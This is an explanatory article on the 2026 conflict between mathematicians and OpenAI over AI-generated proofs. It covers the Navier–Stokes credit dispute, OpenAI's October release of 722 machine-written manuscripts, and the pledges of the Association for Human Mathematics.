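# The Association for Human Mathematics and its rejection of OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics

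## How mathematicians and OpenAI came into conflict, May to September 2026

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a free membership organization that mathematicians launched in September 2026 to defend mathematics as a human activity against AI companies. On October 6, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical papers that one of its unreleased AI models had written. The next day the AHM rejected the release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Relations had already been worsening for months. Many mathematicians first became alarmed in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and the dispute turned bitter in early September over a proof about the motion of fluids.

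Mathematicians settle questions by proof, a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions and earlier theorems to a conclusion. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet settled this way. A conjecture is a proposed answer that nobody has yet proved. Mathematicians normally submit a new proof to a journal, whose editors ask other specialists to check the argument and judge whether it should be published. This process, called peer review, can take years for a long paper.

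A computer can do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a proof in enough detail for software to verify every step. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the one mathematicians set out to prove. A Lean check also does not make a proof easier to read.

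Most of the results in this dispute came from internal models, which a company uses itself but has not released. Outsiders can read such a model's output but cannot run the model, and they depend on the company to tell them how many attempts failed and how much its staff helped.

### The unit-distance result and the Leiden Declaration

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model did so without step-by-step human guidance, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. The disproof is an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement"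 in the count, which means that the number of unit pairs grows faster than n raised to some fixed power greater than 1.

Critics had recently accused OpenAI of overstating an earlier model's part in solving other Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this time a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest honours, called the result a milestone, according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*. The model had used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Quanta Magazine reports that within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other important questions.

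Two weeks later, on June 2, sixteen researchers published a statement of principles, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, presented it against the background of the May result, but work on it had begun at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the drafting took eight months. In it, the researchers set out what they think mathematics stands to lose. AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, which puts pressure on reviewers. Models trained on published papers often fail to cite the people whose ideas they recombine. Companies announce results by press release, sometimes with no paper at all, on a schedule that suits the market. And if money and jobs go to problems that machines can handle,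 mathematicians lose some of their freedom to decide what is worth studying.

The drafters also explained why AI companies care about mathematics. Software can check a formalized proof without human help, so developers have a practically unlimited supply of exercises that can be graded reliably. They hope that a model trained on these exercises will reason better about everything else, and solving famous problems is also good advertising.

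Their recommendations are mostly moderate. They say authors should disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for correctness and actively try to find and credit the sources of an idea. Mathematical societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication and oppose the use of anyone's work as training data without consent. Governments should pay for public computing infrastructure, and companies that work with mathematicians should meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other. The drafters did not call for a boycott, but they asked individuals to consider which AI tools to use, "or whether to use them at all", and to enter only partnerships that respect their listed values. People who later wanted to set conditions for the companies and people who wanted nothing to do with them could both find support in the text.

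The declaration drew unusually broad support. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the world body for the discipline, endorsed it on the first day, although its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society also endorsed it, as did two organizations that promote the use of computers in mathematics. These were a Carnegie Mellon institute for computer-aided reasoning and, in September, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The list of signatories grew from about 130 at publication to more than 2,100 by June 11, according to Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and later to 4,445. Peter Scholze, a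 Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, gave a personal reason for signing. In a statement published in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compared mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care, and explained that he works on his own without AI.

OpenAI replied briefly on August 1. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, each on a problem where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The problems ranged from the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions to the hardness of a lattice problem related to cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, had found the arguments for roughly $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's commercial rates. Staff had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model had formalized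 each argument in Lean. OpenAI expressed deep respect for the Leiden signers but disagreed with them about authorship. Under the declaration, credit belongs to humans and never to an automated system. OpenAI answered that putting a human name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent its origin, and that its staff would take responsibility for correctness without claiming the ideas.

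Both positions have merit. A machine cannot answer a colleague's questions at a conference or feel obliged to correct its record, and it is strange to credit a human with thinking they did not do. The August post also presented OpenAI's best evidence that AI proofs can aid human research, a list of five papers by mathematicians and computer scientists that build on the unit-distance result. One disproves another long-standing conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

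### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter rather than as separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. It remained unknown whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, or "blowup", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

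On September 8, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that blowup can happen, along with a Lean formalization. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D ask for an example in which they don't and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its example, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, becoming ever thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical use.

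By OpenAI's account, it began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as a team of many copies, called agents, that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Encouraged, the staff moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler result and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group to another. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it. The agents had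 exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, his former student, had already spent several years on a method that few others used. They combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that blows up. The outside force was smooth in each layer but could become rough when they added the layers together, and the Clay problem requires a smooth force. Quanta Magazine describes the remaining step as a cascade that keeps the force smooth. It reports that both OpenAI and a rival pair of researchers relied heavily on the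 two Spaniards' work, though OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them.

### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's answer

The rival pair were Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. By August 22, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They planned to make the proof readable before publishing it, but rushed their papers out when OpenAI learned of their progress. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers was "AI slop". Scientific American reports that he posted the results at 11:58 p.m. Eastern time on September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. A statement about OpenAI's conduct accompanied them.

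Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then tried to solve the full Navier–Stokes problem with the approach the pair were using. He described a phone call on September 6 with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. He said Bubeck offered him authorship of a paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and twice asked for Alpöge to be removed. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, he said, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He also disputed Bubeck's assurance that the model had needed very little human input.

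Bubeck responded on X on September 8, and TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares his account with Buckmaster's. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He wrote that the two sides had discussed a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he had thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He said Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster has called the collaboration purely personal. Bubeck apologized for the remark about ruining a career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words" and saying he had withdrawn it immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his staff had acted with integrity throughout and confirmed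 that rumours about Anthropic had prompted the effort.

Nobody outside the call can say who is right about its tone, but the two accounts are closer on substance than the headlines suggested. Bubeck's denial concerns the pair's own Euler paper, while the offer Buckmaster describes concerned a paper on OpenAI's result. Bubeck agrees that he saw Alpöge's employer as an obstacle to that second paper. OpenAI has itself described staff moving agents between problems and passing ideas among them, which partly supports Buckmaster on human input. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team knew fluid dynamics well enough to contribute to the mathematics, which may also be true.

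The harder dispute is about data. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster later said that he had no evidence of this, but that the method of OpenAI's proof and the order of events strongly suggested it. OpenAI insisted that his prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported both remarks in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*. OpenAI's denial goes further than its first statement, and the report gives no reason for the change.

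The resemblance between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's work is, by itself, weak evidence for Buckmaster's inference. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved its Euler problem by entirely different means from the pair's, and the two Euler theorems do differ, since OpenAI's involves no outside force. But the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The dates also leave room for suspicion, because the pair had their verified proof six days before OpenAI began training the new model. There is an innocent explanation for the resemblance, however, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and agents with a stored copy of the internet could presumably read about it there. TNW lists what would settle the matter: which OpenAI products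 and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on data from them, and the agents' logs.

The suspicion was unproven, but it mattered even to people who had never heard of forced blowup. Any mathematician working on an unpublished idea with a commercial AI system now had to wonder whether the company behind it might reach the result first.

### The Caltech Mathathon

The next confrontation came within days, over a two-day "Mathathon" that students at the California Institute of Technology were organizing. LAist's *Caltech students organized a 'Mathathon' sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a competition that Anthropic and OpenAI were set to sponsor. The plan was for 100 teams to use AI on unsolved problems. *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造"垃圾数学"* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that contestants would get 40 hours and $20,000 worth of AI use in the first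 round, and that the two companies had promised a total of $2 million in credits.

On September 9 a group of current and former Caltech mathematicians objected in an open letter. They accused AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" and coined the term "slop mathematics" for what the companies produce (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*). They argued that when a company announces a solution, research mathematicians have to verify it, explain it and sometimes refute it, without pay or credit. They expected the Mathathon to become an advertisement built on the efforts of gifted undergraduates.

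The complaint about unpaid checking only partly applies to the Navier–Stokes proof, because Lean had already verified the steps. Mathematicians still had to understand the argument, and no company was paying them to do that either.

OpenAI withdrew the next day. Dan Roberts, a research lead there, wrote that the company recognized how disruptive AI's rapid progress in mathematics was and wanted to talk more with mathematicians about how to handle it. The organizers, many of them undergraduates, replied that they had never meant to cause such a stir, and that events like theirs help young people stay enthusiastic about mathematics in a confusing time.

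### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the full text on his blog and explained that it came out of a week of discussions among them. They thought the matter was urgent, so they skipped the kind of long consultation that had preceded the Leiden Declaration. The declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), argues that AI companies and mathematicians want different things from the same problems.

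The medallists argue that famous problems have served as landmarks. When only humans could solve them, a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new, and other mathematicians would then spend years giving talks and simplifying the idea until it was fit for a textbook. An AI company that uses such a problem as a benchmark, a test to show off its model's ability, can now get a solution without that understanding, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. Rushed announcements make this worse because they leave no time to isolate the new method or cite the people whose work made it possible. The medallists add that AI-conceived ideas will not become part of living mathematics unless willing mathematicians take them up, and that a flood of "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

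They write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. They ask everyone concerned to address the issues urgently, but make no specific demand of the companies.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, counted more than 7,200 signatures on the declaration's website by September 16. His comments were published two days later in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), where the editors put the figure at over 7,000. Tao's signature drew particular notice because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) quotes him on "that infamous advertisement" and on how he thought the situation had become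 much worse. It also reports that the AHM, which was already being organized before the Navier–Stokes news, launched that week.

Doğan himself was dissatisfied. He wrote that corporations obviously have commercial aims and that mathematicians look naive when they complain about it. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but he pointed out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for producing papers for decades, and he thought 25 Fields medallists had wasted a chance to change that. This criticism seems fair, though it applies more to mathematicians' institutions than to the medallists' account of what the companies are doing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected more of the argument. He thought mathematicians had always relied on theorems they did not fully understand, and that machine-made proofs verified by computer simply add more such theorems.

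Gowers, who had praised the unit-distance proof in May, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the claim that problem-solving is only a tool for reaching understanding. He accepted that some mathematicians see it that way, but said that others, including himself, want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so. He did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free, early access to some models but had never paid him. He also accepted that mathematics was in a crisis and worried that the community might become bitterly divided over it.

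On September 21, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the model it had been training since August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. It also announced that it was working with an independent advisory group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on how to review such results and communicate them to the public.

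## What OpenAI released on October 6 and why it says it did so

At 6 p.m. Eastern time on October 6, OpenAI opened a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes to them. It contained 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by the internal model that had proved the Navier–Stokes result a month earlier. Their subjects ranged from number theory and geometry to mathematical physics, and included a good deal of theoretical computer science. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems still open, though this did not mean it had solved all three.

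OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families, each a group of papers on the same problem or related ones. Families differ in size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who made a reading list from the repository, counted 73 papers in the 40 families on theoretical computer science and 50 in the 37 families on combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks (Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

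*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. That leaves about a tenth with some other kind of progress. According to the same paper, only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general claim false. A machine can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through many candidates, so it matters that most of the results are general proofs.

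### One prompt and three hours

OpenAI says almost every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If OpenAI's description is right, the October results are a much better guide than the Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of agents, to what an ordinary mathematician could do with this model if the company ever sold access to it.

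"A single prompt" could contain only the problem, or it could also suggest a method and list papers to start from. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for the same ten. The repository lists these summaries under "reasoning traces", a label that Leech and colleagues call spurious because the documents are compressed.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson picked out the more than a dozen manuscripts that interested him most, and the ones he links to in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) are dated between September 23 and October 5. OpenAI's staff therefore had at most two weeks to read the finished versions of these manuscripts before the release. Aaronson's impression on October 7 was that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

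### How often the model succeeded

OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It had published no such number with its ten results in August, and the programmer Simon Willison remarked the same day that there was no news of how many problems had used up their budget without a solution (Willison, 2026). Three weeks later, in *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, quoted a source for a rumour that the company had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2% (Persiflage, 2026). A company that reports only its successes can make almost any model look brilliant, so the October figure was a real improvement.

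The model's success rate may differ from 9.3%, the ratio of 372 families to 4,000 attempted problems, because one family may cover several problems on OpenAI's list. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, contains a proof of the conjecture and separate papers on at least three other questions about the limits of efficient computation. If OpenAI's list counted these as four problems, the model solved all four, but they add only one to the 372.

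Other ways of counting give different rates. About 234 of the 372 families (63%) claim a full solution, and 234 out of 4,000 is just under 6%. If each of the 722 manuscripts answered a different problem from the list, the rate would be 18%. Finding the true rate would require knowing which manuscript, if any, goes with each of the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive", but add that it is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a company can raise its rate by picking easier problems.

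Counting the failed attempts raises the cost, because OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results it published. If the failures ran for about as long, the company used roughly 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each family it ended up with, or between about $1,000 and $11,000 on the estimate above. That is still very little for a problem that specialists may have worked on for decades.

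### Five of the problems

One of the easiest results to state is about how many colours you need to colour every point of an endless flat sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven are enough, and in 2018 the amateur mathematician Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not. OpenAI claims in its release that five are not enough either, which would mean the answer is six or seven.

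The result on the **Riemann hypothesis** attracted the most attention. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula predicts how many there are below any number x. The prediction is always a little off. The size of the error depends on the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be pictured as a point on a map. The inputs that matter are the "nontrivial zeros", where the function equals zero, and they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line of the strip, where the real part is exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along the edges of the strip that becomes ever narrower higher up.

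OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The prediction for the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most about x^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^80, there are more than 10^77 primes. The new theorem limits the error to roughly 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^40. The manuscript proves the same 7/8 bound for the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

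Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal", TechSpot reports. The proof has a Lean formalization, and there is less doubt than usual about what the computer checked because, as Leech and colleagues point out, the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. They also note that OpenAI did not obtain this result by its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. In November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) recalled feeling that a new dawn of mathematics had arrived.

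**The Unique Games Conjecture.** Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with a list of unknowns, each of which can take one of a fixed set of values, and a list of rules that each connect two unknowns. Under every rule, the value of one unknown determines the value of the other. If some solution obeys all the rules, a computer can easily find one by guessing one value and following the rules from there. But this method fails if even a few rules must be broken. The conjecture is that no efficient program can then tell the puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from those in which hardly any can. Like most claims of this kind, it assumes that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

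The manuscript proves this by giving an efficient procedure for turning any case of 3SAT, a logic problem known to be hard in this sense, into a puzzle. The procedure works for any two fractions ε and δ, however small. If the logic problem has a solution, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the puzzle's rules can hold together, and if it has none, at most a fraction δ can. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

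Computer scientists care about this because the conjecture implies that, for many practical-sounding problems, the best known approximate methods cannot be improved. One such problem, Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 88% of the maximum possible number of such links. A second manuscript in the same family proves, without using the conjecture, that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as 3SAT.

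The Unique Games proof has a Lean formalization, but specialists have had great trouble reading it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years and is married to Aaronson, told him that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She found a bizarre new code at the centre of the argument, citations that were often irrelevant, and no explanation of why earlier work could be used despite known impossibility results. Fortnow asked Claude for a better version and got one. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. The answer is not obvious, since rewriting a paper with a model costs very little. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) adds that most or perhaps all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts.

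**L = RL = BPL.** These are classes of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a billion symbols, the logarithm is about 30, so a program can remember its place and keep a few running counts, but it cannot copy out what it has read. L contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve within this limit. BPL contains those that a program can solve if it may also flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer, and RL is the same except that the program can err in only one direction. The manuscript proves that all three classes are the same, so coin flips don't let such a program solve any more problems. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted this, but that a whole community of researchers was trying to prove it.

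**Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers.** The equation y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides, for any equation of this general type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the question stayed open for fractions. The obvious strategy was to find a formula that picks out the whole numbers from the fractions, so that the 1970 theorem would carry over, but nobody could find one. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript does without such a formula and concludes that no method exists for fractions either.

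This theorem was much less well established than the Riemann result. Its proof depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release, both in advanced number theory. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof, even if its own 62 pages are correct.

### How much a computer had checked

OpenAI states in the repository's README, its introductory file, that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that not all of them have Lean formalizations. It also warns there that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted by Fortnow. OpenAI set up a procedure for revising papers and a public history file, which by October 10 listed three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones.

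OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. The total is 719 rather than 722, presumably because of the three withdrawals. OpenAI has promised to add more formalizations as it obtains them. For now, the README's warning applies to more than half of the manuscripts, and a reader who wants to build on one has to check first whether its main result has been formalized.

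### OpenAI's reasons and promises

OpenAI's short post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains the company's reasons for the release, starting with the value of the results themselves. The company wants them to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and to make further progress possible. This is a serious argument, because once a theorem is public, anybody can use it, including people who will never have access to the model. For example, Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite the Riemann result, and by October 10 they could point to a follow-up outside the release.

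OpenAI also defends the testing that produced the results. The advisory group had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI replied that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. Open problems do have some merit as a test, because a model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody has found. But the need for tests does not explain why OpenAI had to try thousands of problems that people were working on, and it is irrelevant to whether the company should have published hundreds of answers on the same evening.

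A better argument for publishing quickly, which OpenAI does not make in the post, is that secrecy was already doing harm. Rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture circulated before the release. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result on the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). While OpenAI kept its proofs secret, people in the affected fields had to guess whether their current projects were still worth finishing. Publication ended the guessing for 372 groups of problems, but a list of solved problems would have done the same, and OpenAI could have released the papers as they became readable.

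The rest of OpenAI's case consists of promises. OpenAI wrote that it wants to "directly empower scientists" and is working to release the model responsibly. Releasing it would answer a good part of the criticism, since mathematicians could then run the model themselves, see how often it fails and ask it to explain its proofs. The company also promises to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results by AI. Funding these is sensible because few people can follow the proofs, but the post gives no release date for the model and no budget for the workshops.

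OpenAI also said it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations, would keep looking for a home for the papers that is run by the mathematical community, and would improve the citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. The last commitment is close to an admission that the October manuscripts were not good enough in those respects. The post does not mention the AHM. It came out a day before the association's statement, so it cannot be a reply to it.

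## The Association for Human Mathematics and what its members pledge

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) introduced itself in a short announcement on the blog Proofs and Prompts on September 12, 24 days before OpenAI opened its repository on October 6. It described itself as "run collectively by mathematicians at all career stages" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). The AHM's communications group signed the announcement and named no founders, president or board. The blog received the text on September 11, the day the Fields medallists published their declaration. The organizers had begun work before the Navier–Stokes news, so neither that news nor the declaration can have first prompted them.

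Some mathematicians were already calling on colleagues in August to refuse to work with AI companies. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, had just learned that OpenAI's Astra model had proved the existence of a "nonsofic" group. A group, roughly, is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. In 1999 Mikhail Gromov asked, in effect, whether every group is sofic. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu explains that for about 15 years most mathematicians had expected the answer to be no, but that proving any given group nonsofic is very hard. Chu was shocked, then angry, and told colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

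Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* reports that Chu also wanted a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. The same post mentions a preprint, *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, which argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. The AHM's announcement mentions neither writer, and the association asks less of its members than either wanted.

Membership is free, and joining a working group is optional. The groups focus mainly on teaching, hiring practices and journal policies. The AHM wants them to produce policy proposals and tools for journals, departments and professional organizations, and in its announcement it specifically invites editors whose journals are overrun with AI-generated submissions. On October 22, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), an article on the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, still listed the groups'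 proposals among the things to watch for.

The AHM welcomed "anyone" in its September announcement, but its sign-up page limits membership to the mathematical research community "at the graduate level and higher". That limit would exclude, for example, the undergraduates who helped organize the Caltech Mathathon.

### The three commitments

Every member of the Association for Human Mathematics makes two commitments and agrees to tell their collaborators about them. A third commitment is optional. The full wording is on the association's *Members* page.

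Under the first commitment, members do not work with commercial AI companies "by providing technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". The AHM's announcement had summarized this more narrowly, as a promise not to work *for* AI companies. The commitment makes no exception for unpaid help, so a professor who answers a company's questions once, as a favour, would break it by providing consultation, despite not working for the company. The commitment covers only commercial companies, so members remain free to work with a university laboratory that builds AI models.

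The second commitment is not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models. The AHM lists papers, reviews, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books. Referees normally send their reports to an editor in confidence, so the AHM evidently uses "publish" to mean more than making something public.

Members who take the third commitment form the AI-free caucus and "do not use AI models in a research capacity". The AHM says, for example, that they find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting an AI tool. The public membership list marks each of them with a small empty square, which many mathematicians also put at the end of a proof.

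The AHM sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, and Actu Alt Plus points out that joining is a public signature and creates no rule for any journal or university. Colleagues would probably notice if a member took a job at OpenAI, but it would be much harder for them to find out that a caucus member had asked a chatbot for a hint. The pledge therefore depends on members' honesty and on their names being public.

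### What a member may and may not do

The AHM refers questions about membership to a separate FAQ. The answers in this table are based only on the wording of the commitments, and "probably" marks the cases where that wording is open to interpretation.

| Activity | Member outside the caucus | Member of the AI-free caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Advise an AI company, paid or unpaid | No | No |
| Appear in an AI company's advertisement | No | No |
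| Submit a referee report that a model wrote | No | No |
| Ask a model for a counterexample | Yes | No |
| Find a proof with a model's help and write it up oneself | Yes | No |
| Check a proof in Lean without using AI | Yes | Yes |
| Have a model formalize a proof for private checking | Yes | Probably not |
| Publish a model's translation of one's own lecture | Probably not | Probably not |
| Read and cite one of OpenAI's manuscripts | Yes | Yes |
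| Ask a chatbot to plan a holiday | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a member outside the caucus suspects that every network of a certain kind has some property, and asks a chatbot to look for an exception. The chatbot finds one with 30 points. The member checks it by hand, works out why it lacks the property and publishes a paper about it in their own words. The commitments allow this and do not require the member to mention the chatbot. In that respect they are looser than the Leiden Declaration, which calls for authors to disclose their use of AI. A caucus member would not be allowed to ask a chatbot for an exception.

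Any member may use Lean, because it is not an AI model. But writing a long proof in Lean by hand is slow, and people increasingly have a model do it. A member outside the caucus may have a model write Lean code to check a proof, but it is less clear whether they may then publish the code. The AHM's list of mathematical texts doesn't include computer code, though the list may not be complete. For a caucus member, it is doubtful whether the pledge allows using a model this way even in private. Checking a proof isn't one of the AHM's three examples of core activities, but it is hard to call it anything other than research.

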